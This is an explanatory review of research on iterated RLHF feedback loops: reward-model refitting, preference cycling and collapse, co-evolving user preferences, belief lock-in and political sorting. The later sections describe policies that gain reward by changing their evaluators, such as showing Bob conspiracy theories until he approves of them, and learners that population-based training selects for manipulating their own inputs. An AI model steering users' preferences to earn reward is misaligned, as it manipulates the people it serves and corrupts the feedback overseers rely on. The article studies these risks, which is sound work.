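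Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with neural networks. The policy chose ten numbers, and the true quality had a single sharp peak. When the reward model had two layers of 32 units, standard training was far from the peak after 4,000 rounds. With two layers of 256, it came much closer, and collapse largely disappeared.

The small network also did well if it kept training on all past responses. The policy produced five new responses per round, and raising the number of recent responses kept from 1 to 500 didn't reliably prevent collapse.

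### Testing the correction

To restore the missing term, Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The exact term requires the inverse of $H$, which is too expensive to compute for a large network, so they approximate it. For a reward model trained with squared error, the policy's adjusted reward becomes

$$r_\theta(y)-c\,\big(r_\theta(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\|^2,$$

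where $U(y)$ is the true quality and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. But it needs to know the true quality. If $c\,\|\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\|^2$ equals 1, the adjusted reward is simply $U(y)$, and the policy no longer depends on the reward model at all.

A second version, called lookahead, compares the latest reward model's score for a response with the previous model's, so it doesn't need the response's true quality. If the latest update lowered the score, the response was probably overrated and may still be, so the correction lowers its reward further.

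The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, with 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens, and training made the response with the highest adjusted reward more likely. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model. The trained policies then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

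| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is clear, but FPO had more information than standard training. It used the simulated true preferences to choose which responses to reinforce, while standard training used only the reward model's scores. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from anticipating the refit.

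Lookahead FPO, the version developers could use, has a small advantage. Almost half of the comparisons were ties, and its win rate is 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once. The experiment took about ten hours and ran mostly on a laptop.

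The rater is also an odd stand-in for a person. It was a copy of the policy without the new training, and it gave higher scores to text that it could predict more easily. FPO with access to these scores therefore favours responses that the original model would be likely to give. It may have won partly by keeping the policy close to the original, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the original model, which would help to settle this.

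### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces errors, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it can leave a policy stuck far from the best outcome. The findings differ partly because Wolf and colleagues compared later rounds with the first, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared the final policy with the true optimum or with a policy trained by FPO. A policy can improve on its first round and still fall far short of the optimum. In the neural-network simulation, standard training did improve true quality somewhat early on.

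The experiments also differ in design:

| | Wolf and colleagues, most reliable setting | Wolf and colleagues, least reliable setting | Gauthier and colleagues, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for each refit | All rounds | Equal samples from all rounds | Latest 50 responses |
| Policy starts from | Original model | Previous policy | Previous policy |
| Reward model starts from | Same base model each time | Same base model each time | Previous reward model |
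| Rounds | 4 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Outcome | Improves, then levels off | Fails to recover | Stays far from the optimum |

Data retention explains only part of the difference. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling all comparisons, and Gauthier and colleagues nearly solved the problem by keeping the full history. But Wolf and colleagues also saw large improvements when they discarded all but the latest comparisons.

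In that setting, the policy started over each round. Restarting may matter as much as retention, since it also erases whatever the policy had learned about exploiting errors. Wolf and colleagues let policies continue between rounds instead, and they also saw failures. Gauthier and colleagues never restarted the policy, so their experiments can't show whether restarting would have prevented collapse.

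The reward model's capacity matters in both studies, but parameter count alone doesn't predict its effect. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were about 40 to 100 times smaller than the rater, yet retraining still helped. The effect probably depends on whether the reward model can represent the rater's preferences among the responses the policy might move to. A small language model may be able to do this for ordinary answers, but a network with 32 units per layer had trouble fitting a sharp peak in ten dimensions.

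None of this shows which conditions hold for commercial systems. Their reward models are far larger, but their policies also explore a far wider range of responses, and the preferences they must learn are more complicated than a single peak.

### Repeated training without a reward model

Retraining can also go wrong without a reward model. Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. IPO maximizes how often the policy's response would be preferred to a sampled response, minus a KL penalty. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, so any problem must come from the feedback loop.

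Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$. Each round's policy depends on the last in two ways. The reference policy is a blend of the latest policy, with weight $\alpha$, and a fixed policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A share $s$ of the sampled responses comes from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\ \propto\ \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{w_t(i)/\tau},\qquad w_t(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\big[s\,\pi_t(j)+(1-s)\,\pi_0(j)\big],$$

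where $w_t(i)$ is the win rate of response $i$. With $\alpha=0$ the reference never changes, and with $\alpha=1$ it is always the latest policy.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. The margin over an even split is $a=0.3$. Let $\alpha=0.5$, $s=1$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be an even mix. The starting policy gives A 60% of the time. The table shows the shares of A, B and C after each round.

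| Round | 1/τ = 1 | 1/τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 1 | 46, 24, 30 | 41, 11, 48 |
| 2 | 39, 27, 34 | 17, 20, 62 |
| 3 | 35, 30, 35 | 10, 52, 38 |
| 4 | 34, 31, 35 | 21, 63, 15 |
| 5 | 33, 32, 34 | 55, 36, 9 |
| 6 | 33, 33, 34 | 63, 14, 23 |

The policy settles at the even mix with the heavier penalty, but with the lighter one it moves from A to C to B and back to A in six rounds. As a response becomes more common, the response that beats it wins more often and eventually takes over.

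Near the even mix, each update does two things to the policy's deviation from it. The reference keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the deviation, and the cycle adds a push at right angles to it, with relative size $as/(\sqrt3\,\tau)$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the deviation's length changes by the factor

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2s^2}{3\tau^2}}.$$

This is 0.53 for $1/\tau=1$ and 1.15 for $1/\tau=6$, and it passes 1 at $1/\tau=5$. If $\alpha=1$, it exceeds 1 for any positive $s$, so the policy can't settle. Reducing $s$ or $\alpha$ makes the loop more stable.

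The factor describes only small deviations. Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point if

$$\alpha+\frac{s}{2\tau}\,\|A\|<1,$$

where $A$ is the matrix of the differences $P_{ij}-\tfrac12$ and $\|A\|$ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. For this cycle $\|A\|$ is about 0.52, so the left side is 0.76 when $1/\tau=1$. The guarantee ends at $1/\tau\approx1.9$, although small deviations still die out up to 5. It gets weaker as the number of possible responses grows, because $\|A\|$ can grow with it.

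Direct preference optimization (DPO) is more sensitive. Its scores have to reproduce win rates through the Bradley-Terry formula. Near an even split, the formula's slope is 1/4, so a given difference in win rates requires a score difference four times as large. In the same example, instability begins at $1/\tau=1.25$ instead of 5.

### Collapse onto one response

If people's preferences follow a consistent ranking, they contain no cycle for the policy to follow, but the policy may end up giving only one response. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time. Against any mix of the two, A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's. If the reference initially gives A and B equal probability and $\tau=0.1$, each round adds 2 to A's log-odds, and the reference carries over a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous value.

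With $\alpha=0$, A's share is 88% in every round. With $\alpha=0.5$, it rises to 98%, and with $\alpha=0.9$, it ends up so near 100% that B almost disappears. With $\alpha=1$, the odds of A over B grow without limit. The policy ranks the two responses correctly but stops giving B, which people prefer 30% of the time. If that 30% reflects real differences between people and not just noise, some users no longer get the answer they want.

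Chen and colleagues prove that when $\alpha=1$ the policy converges to the top response alone. Their proof assumes that some responses come from a fixed source, and that preferences between responses far apart in the ranking are at least as strong as those between closer ones. With $\alpha<1$ the policy keeps some variety, but their lower bound on the top response's share approaches 100% as $s/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ grows. They conclude that more on-policy sampling increases concentration. In the example with two responses, however, $s$ makes no difference, and refreshing the reference is enough to cause the same collapse even if every sampled response comes from a fixed source.

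This resembles what Wolf and colleagues saw when they continued training from earlier policies. Each new KL penalty then measured distance from the latest starting point, and the responses became less varied. But their policies concentrated on responses the rater disliked, because the reward model also made errors.

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions with HelpSteer, a dataset from NVIDIA in which people scored about 35,000 responses on several qualities. They took four responses to the same prompt, picked a quality at random for each pair, and turned the difference in scores into a probability that one response would be preferred to the other. After filtering, they had 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. They then applied the update formula for 3,000 rounds.

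The cyclic sets produced larger swings on average as $\alpha$ or $s/\tau$ increased, though results varied widely between sets. For consistent rankings, larger values made the final policy less varied, and in many cases that policy gave almost only the top response. The scores come from people, but the experiment involved no new human feedback and no language model training. It also does not measure how common cycles are in practice, because judging each pair on a randomly chosen quality can create a cycle even if every rater's overall ranking is consistent.

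## What happens when the people giving feedback change too?

The raters in those simulations never changed their preferences. A person who reads a chatbot's answers every day for a year may come to like its style or tire of it, and either change would affect the comparisons that the next reward model learns from.

### Two styles that start out equal

A small invented model illustrates the possibilities. A chatbot can answer in a chatty or a brisk style, and at first people like both equally. Let $r$ be the reward model's score for the chatty style minus its score for the brisk one. If the reference policy uses both styles equally often, the exact KL-regularized policy is chatty a share $\sigma(r/\tau)$ of the time. Suppose exposure shifts people's taste in proportion to how far this share is from one half, with strength $k$. With unlimited comparisons, the refitted reward model matches the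 new taste exactly, so the next gap is

$$r'=k\big(\sigma(r/\tau)-\tfrac12\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry model can always fit a single pair of styles, so the response channel has no effect here. If $k$ were zero, the gap would vanish after one refit. Any other behaviour is due to the judgement channel.

A small gap grows or shrinks by the factor $k/(4\tau)$ per round. The table starts each case with a gap of 0.01.

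| Round | k = 1, τ = 0.5 | k = 1, τ = 0.1 | k = −1, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.150 | −0.150 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.460 | −0.460 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.493 | −0.493 |

With $k=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, any gap shrinks toward zero. With $\tau=0.1$, the policy reacts more sharply to the scores, and the gap grows to about 0.49. The chatbot is then chatty 99.3% of the time, although people choose the chatty answer in only 62% of comparisons. If the first gap had been $-0.01$, the chatbot would have ended up brisk 99.3% of the time. Sampling error can determine which style the chatbot ends up with, because the typical error in the gap is 0.01 even with 40,000 comparisons.

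At either resting point, the reward model correctly predicts that people will choose the favoured style 62% of the time. Its loss is 0.664, slightly lower than the 0.693 it would have if people still liked both styles equally. A developer could not tell from the fit that the chatbot had created the preference.

A negative $k$ means that people tire of whatever they see most. With $k=-1$ and $\tau=0.1$, each refit favours the style that people have been seeing least, the next policy overuses it, and the favoured style alternates forever.

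### Preferences that follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a similar loop with any number of items. Each item $x$ has a list of features $\varphi(x)$ of length 1, and a vector $w$ describes what users currently like. The reward of an item is the inner product $r(x)=\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle$. Each round has three steps:

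1. The model generates several candidates, and a user picks one. The chance of picking an item is proportional to $e^{\kappa r(x)}$, where $\kappa$ sets how sharply users discriminate.
2. The developer trains the next model on a mixture of data. A share $\eta$ consists of users' picks, and the rest comes from a fixed reference source.
3. Users' preferences move a fraction $b$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

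If users choose from very many candidates, the updates are

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\eta\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{\kappa r_t(x)}}{\sum_z p_t(z)\,e^{\kappa r_t(z)}},\qquad w_{t+1}=(1-b)\,w_t+b\sum_x p_{t+1}(x)\,\varphi(x).$$

The loop is close to iterated RLHF, but it has no reward model. When $\eta=1$, the first update gives the exact KL-regularized policy for the users' current rewards, with $\tau=1/\kappa$. The developer resets the reference policy to the latest policy every round.

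Without reference data, every item has its own resting point, where the model produces only that item and users' preferences match its features. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to such a point if it starts close enough and no other item has the same features. They describe this as lock-in by an item with a sufficient initial advantage, and the advantage their proof requires is very large. If the items' features are unrelated (orthogonal), the item must already make up more than 87.5% of the output, and users must already strongly favour it. If users choose between only two candidates and $\kappa=5$, the required share is above 99.99%.

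With enough reference data, the model and the preferences converge to a single resting point from any start. The proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem again and requires

$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\kappa}(2+e^{2\kappa}),\quad L_w=2\kappa e^{4\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa=5$, the value in the experiments, the condition allows users' picks to make up only about one ten-billionth of the data. The condition is very cautious, because even if users picked at random ($\kappa=0$), it would require more than five sixths of the data to come from the reference, when any amount of reference data would be enough.

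A version with two items of unrelated features gives a more useful estimate. Suppose the reference is an even mix and one item has a small lead $u$, so that its share is $\tfrac12+u$. Once preferences have caught up, its reward is $2u$ higher than the other item's. Users' picks then raise the lead to about $u(1+\kappa/2)$, and mixing in the reference data multiplies it by $\eta$. The lead dies out if $\eta(1+\kappa/2)<1$, which at $\kappa=5$ means that users' picks must make up less than about 29% of the data. If they make up half, the lead grows until the item has about 73% of the output. The speed $b$ doesn't affect the threshold. If preferences stayed evenly balanced instead of following the model, any amount of reference data would restore the even mix.

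The main experiment used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users selected 5,000 of 10,000 generated images. When the generator trained only on the selected images and the users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When reference data made up 90% of the training data, the ten classes stayed about equally common under both initial preferences. Lock-in and stability both occurred even though the experiment was far from meeting the conditions of the proofs.

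The experiment shows less about changing preferences. Wei and colleagues set $b=0.01$, so over 20 rounds preferences could move at most 18% of the way toward the model's output. They also started with users who fully preferred airplanes, the class that later took over, so the output would have filled with airplanes even if preferences had stayed fixed. They report that varying $b$ mainly changed how fast preferences drifted.

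Developers can also use the reference data to protect rare content. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of these were expensive to collect. When an evenly split reference set supplied half the data, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When it supplied 80%, all four stayed above 9%. A reference mix chosen by their algorithm supplied a third of the data and also met the target, at about two thirds of the cost.

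### When another model's users shape the data

Developers also train on text and images from other companies' models, so one model's data may reflect the choices of another model's users. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, each trained on a mixture of real data, the other model's outputs and outputs that users have selected. Each model's users have fixed preferences. Under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining converges to a unique stable pair of models if both mixtures contain enough real data.

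With a single model, adding more user-selected data brings its output closer to what users like. With two models, it can do the opposite. Let $J$ be the average reward that users assign to a model's output at the stable point, and let $\lambda$ be the share of user-selected data in its training mixture. If developers add selected data and keep the amount of other data the same, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\lambda}=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle\nabla J,\;S\,v\big\rangle.$$

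Here $v$ is the direction in which the selected data push the model's parameters, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that raises users' reward fastest. The matrix $S$ converts the initial push into its final effect, after the two models have reacted to each other and settled, and it can rotate a helpful push into a harmful one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caption model and an image model train on each other's output, and users care about caption accuracy. Selecting captions raises accuracy by 1 point but lowers detail by 2 points. For each point of detail lost, the image model produces vaguer pictures, which lower the next captions' accuracy by 0.8 points. A developer who stopped after the first round would see only the 1-point gain and conclude that selection had helped. From the second round on, accuracy is 0.6 points below where it started ($1-0.8\times2=-0.6$).

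The paper also illustrates the effect with captions and images, but retraining wouldn't converge with the numbers it uses. One kind of disturbance grows by a factor of about 1.64 each time it passes through both models, so retraining would move them away from the example's stable point. The invented version above does converge, so the reversal doesn't depend on this flaw.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on two image generators. A formula, rather than people, selected warm-coloured images for one and cool-coloured images for the other. Half of each generator's data was real. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm generator's data, raising the selected share from 50% to 60%. The extra images raised the warm generator's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger.

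### Can raters' choices change while their values stay the same?

The two-style model assumes that exposure changes what people choose. Raters' choices could change even if their underlying values did not, because they have to decide how to apply those values to each pair. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people.

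Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains a point for every coin and 50 points for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. A rater can judge a path by the points it earns or by how far it departs from the best possible play. These criteria sometimes conflict, for example when a path collects coins but leads away from the goal.

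In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's points, 43 saw how far it departed from the best play, and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anybody to use these figures, but each display shifted people's choices towards the criterion it showed ($p<0.01$ for both). Reward functions fitted to these choices also led to near-optimal play more often than those fitted to the choices of the group without a display. The exception was the points criterion with the largest training sets, where both did so equally often.

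In the second experiment, the researchers removed the display and taught people one of the criteria beforehand, with ten people per group and 50 pairs each. Both kinds of training shifted people's choices ($p<0.01$). When people trained on one game and then judged paths in another, only the simpler points criterion carried over. The researchers suspect the harder one had tired people out. In a third experiment, they changed only the wording of the question, and this change had a significant effect in some settings.

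All participants in one experiment learned the same scoring rules, so the differences in their feedback show that people with the same values can produce different training data. Random mistakes average out as developers collect more comparisons, but a shift of many raters in the same direction does not. The researchers deliberately designed the influences on raters and measured their effects within a study session, so the experiments don't show that months of using a chatbot would have a similar effect.

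### Do language models shift opinions?

Most of the evidence on language models concerns opinions. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted their views on the topic. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that found AI-powered search and chatbots influenced their users. It adds that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

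The loop depends on how much of a shift remains when people next give feedback. In the two-style model with $k=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the gap shrinks to zero if less than 40% of the shift in taste remains by then. A shift in opinion may also leave feedback unchanged. For example, someone whose view of a tax has changed may still choose the same answer about it because that answer is clearer.

Qiu and colleagues propose that feedback between people and language models can lock a whole population into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, an AI and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same unknown number, and each user keeps taking noisy measurements of it. The AI learns from the users' current beliefs, weighting each user's stated confidence by $\lambda_1$, and each user learns from the AI's belief with weight $\lambda_2$. The AI's belief came partly from the users, but they treat it as an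 independent source, so they count their own evidence again.

Each pass from the users to the AI and back multiplies existing confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this factor is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely settles on a wrong value. If the factor is at most 1, the group finds the correct value.

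With 100 users and weights of 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so even modest trust can be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each source less in a larger group. The AI's weights matter just as much. If it gives all users together the weight of a single opinion, then $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$ and the factor is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI's belief more than their own, however many users there are.

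They also simulated the process with a language model. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy read all the opinions and played an expert whom the others consulted. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence from outside the group.

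### What real users wrote

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics near the root. They counted diversity as low if two randomly chosen concepts usually lay in the same small branch. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

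If the feedback loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. The researchers then looked for a sudden change in the trend when a new model version replaced an old one, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. They also analysed the most active 1% of users, accounting for each person's usual diversity. All six versions of this analysis gave an estimated decline, but only two of the estimates were significant, and the main one was not ($p=0.07$).

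Qiu and colleagues call this evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. One possible cause is that a new version might be better at certain tasks and draw users towards them. The data also record what people wrote about, not what they believed or which of two answers they preferred. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so the researchers assume that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general.

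### When some users leave

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a model serves one group badly and that group's members stop contributing. They had no access to real user data, so they simulated the departures with a fixed schedule.

In their main task, a language model continued news articles, and a classifier labeled each continuation as left-leaning or right-leaning. Left-leaning articles represented the disadvantaged group, whose share of the data fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. On a balanced test set, an unbiased model should produce right-leaning continuations about half the time. The table gives the share of right-leaning continuations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

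| Training text | Each round starts from | Before the loop | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Previous model | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Written by the model | Previous model | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Written by people | Base model | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Written by the model | Base model | 55.9% | 64.9% |

When training used human-written text, bias rose by only four or five percentage points as the group shares changed. Training on the model's own text added more bias, especially when each round started from the previous round's model.

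Another comparison, using the older Llama 2 7B, casts doubt on how much the departures contributed, because it shows no consistent effect from them. When the left-leaning group shrank from 40%, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0%. When the group stayed at 40%, the right-leaning share reached 74.6% with new prompts each round and 70.6% with the same prompts every round. When the group started at 20%, the final figures were 69.3%, 67.8% and 67.0% respectively, so the right-leaning share ended slightly higher with a shrinking group than with a constant one.

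In the test closest to RLHF, which used DPO, bias fell from 63.1% to 61.3% when each round continued from the previous model, and to 62.5% when each round started from the base model. Wang and colleagues had chosen the better response in each pair only for its coherence, so the pairs contained no direct political preference.

The group also shrank by the same amount however well the model served it, so the feedback loop was not closed. Real users might leave faster or slower, or come back when the model improves.

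### When users choose between models

People who leave one chatbot often move to another. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, ask whether such moves could make competing models politically different. They start from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 people in the United States evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose which one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, people returned to a model they had previously preferred.

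To test how such audiences might affect a model, the researchers trained pairs of identical models with DPO on simulated feedback. One model's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's 90% Republican. Each simulated user preferred the available answer most popular with their party in real surveys. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly, and repeated the experiment five times for each kind of model.

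| Model | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers did not compare two models with the same audience. But in all 15 runs, the model with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. The Qwen models also differed on political topics that the researchers had left out of the training data, while the other two did so less consistently.

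The experiment exaggerates both the political sorting and the agreement within each party. With weaker training, the Qwen pair differed on only 3.1% of the questions and the Mistral pair on 3.8%. In a single series of runs with a smaller Qwen model, pooling the feedback also reduced the share of different answers, from 31.9% with separate audiences to 3.8% when both models learned from the whole population. That matches the two-style model, in which both chatbots would learn the same taste from a common source of feedback.

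A provider could also keep a politically mixed audience by having one model answer each side differently. When the researchers stated each user's party in the training data, Mistral later gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of the test questions. Qwen hardly did this. Each result comes from a single training run.

Törnberg and colleagues simulated the whole loop with 5,000 users and four models. Users preferred models politically close to them. Each model moved towards the average view of its users, while a penalty pulled it back towards a shared baseline. Small initial differences between models could grow, and the models mostly kept their original left-to-right order. Randomly reassigning users' feedback among the models largely removed the effect.

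Political differences between models may grow or shrink, depending on how strongly users react to them. The human experiment can't determine how strong that reaction is. A 10-point gap between the parties could mean that people react strongly to a slight difference or weakly to a larger one. In the simulation, differences grew at some reaction strengths consistent with the data and shrank at others.

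### Which links have researchers measured?

Together, these studies cover several links of the loop, but none follows real people through a complete round.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Raters with the same values can give different preferences | Measured in people, using a game |
| Language models can shift users' opinions | Measured in people, in the experiments that Wei and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues cite |
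| The shift lasts and changes which responses people choose | Not measured in these studies |
| Users write about a narrower range of ideas after model updates | Mixed evidence from real conversations, cause unknown |
| Political identity affects which model people choose | Measured in people |
| Different audiences push models apart | Measured in real models with simulated feedback |
| The resulting differences change who uses each model | Only simulated |
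| Users whom a model serves badly stop giving feedback | Assumed by Wang and colleagues |

Two proposed experiments would provide some of the missing evidence. Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose between the models with Democratic and Republican audiences without telling them which is which. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized trials with chatbot users. AI companies could run these on their own products, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

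Such a trial could estimate $k$ directly. Suppose that for several months one group of users gets chatty answers 75% of the time and the other gets them 25% of the time. Both groups then compare the same pairs of answers. If $k=1$, the first group should choose the chatty answer about 56% of the time and the second about 44%. A few hundred people per group would be enough to detect that difference. Recording who stopped using the chatbot in each group would also measure the participation channel.

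## Is a stable reward model one that serves people's interests?

Until somebody runs such a trial, developers mostly have to judge the loop by how well the reward model fits the feedback they collect. Suppose the fit is good and refitting keeps returning the same reward model. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. Retraining has converged, so the reward model is the best fit to the feedback that its own policy brings about.
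2. The reward model therefore predicts accurately what people prefer.
3. The policy earns high scores from this reward model, so it gives people what they prefer.
4. Giving people what they prefer serves their interests.

Much of the argument that a stable reward model serves people's interests holds if preferences are fixed, everyone affected gives feedback, and the reward model can represent what they want. Otherwise each step of the argument can fail. In the example about the number of paragraphs, the stable reward model scored a useless six-paragraph answer above an excellent three-paragraph one. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that people get what they prefer either. If 62% of people choose the chatty answer, a policy can still be chatty 99% of the time. People may also like an answer that harms them, such as one that encourages an impulsive plan.

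If the policy has changed people's preferences, it is also unclear whether "what people prefer" means their preferences before, during or after the change.

### One person, two stable reward models

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where a system's actions can change the person who evaluates them. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a cognitive state $h$ (written $\theta$ in the paper), which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, including tastes, beliefs and moods. An action $a$ in state $s$ can change both the world and the person, with probabilities $P(s',h'\mid s,h,a)$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_h(s,a)$, so the same action can be good by a person's standards in one cognitive state and bad by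 their standards in another.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers as soon as the system stops showing them.

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for leaving him alone | Reward for showing him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to Bob's current evaluations, deploys the policy that scores highest under it, and repeats. If Bob starts in his natural state, the policy leaves him alone and his evaluations stay the same. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the policy keeps showing him theories and he keeps approving of them. Both reward models are stable and predict Bob's evaluations perfectly, so retraining won't move the developer from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues likewise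 note that periodic retraining may not help a person who is already "locked in", because that person may ask for more of the same.

As with the two-style chatbot, a stable reward model matches people's current preferences, but its stability doesn't show whether their preferences would have come to match a very different model equally well.

To compare the two policies, we have to choose which version of Bob's preferences to judge them by. The table gives each policy's total reward over ten steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

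| Whose evaluation counts | Never show theories | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Adding up the middle row treats 100 points from one Bob as worth the same as 100 points from the other, and it's unclear what would justify that. So the total doesn't establish that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, even though he ends up satisfied nearly all the time. Carroll and colleagues also point out that each Bob could exaggerate. Natural Bob could report −10,000 instead of −100 to stop the system from changing him, the other Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and so on without end.

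### Having an effect and being selected for it

If Bob starts in his natural state, ordinary retraining never shows him a conspiracy theory, because each refit takes his current evaluations as given and he hates the idea. A policy trained to maximize his total reward over three or more steps will show him conspiracy theories from the start, because it loses 100 in reward once and then gains 100 at every later step.

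Ordinary retraining can change people, for example if it happens to make a chatbot a little chattier and users get used to that. But it doesn't select a policy for having this effect, unlike training that counts rewards from after the change.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a learner can move from one kind of process to the other without anyone changing its objective. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. The learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it is too weak to discover the behaviour.

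In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If its predictions had no effect on the numbers, the best prediction would be zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number every time adds about 0.25 to the error on that number and removes all of the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

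An ordinary learner that reduces its error on the current numbers passes this test, because predicting 0.5 only increases that error. The researchers then added population-based training, a standard technique that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier numbers to predict, so they did better and were copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

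In another test, an agent plays a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward at the next step by a full point. The agent's objective counted only the current reward, so it should always defect. It did so under ordinary training, but population-based training again often led to cooperation, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent.

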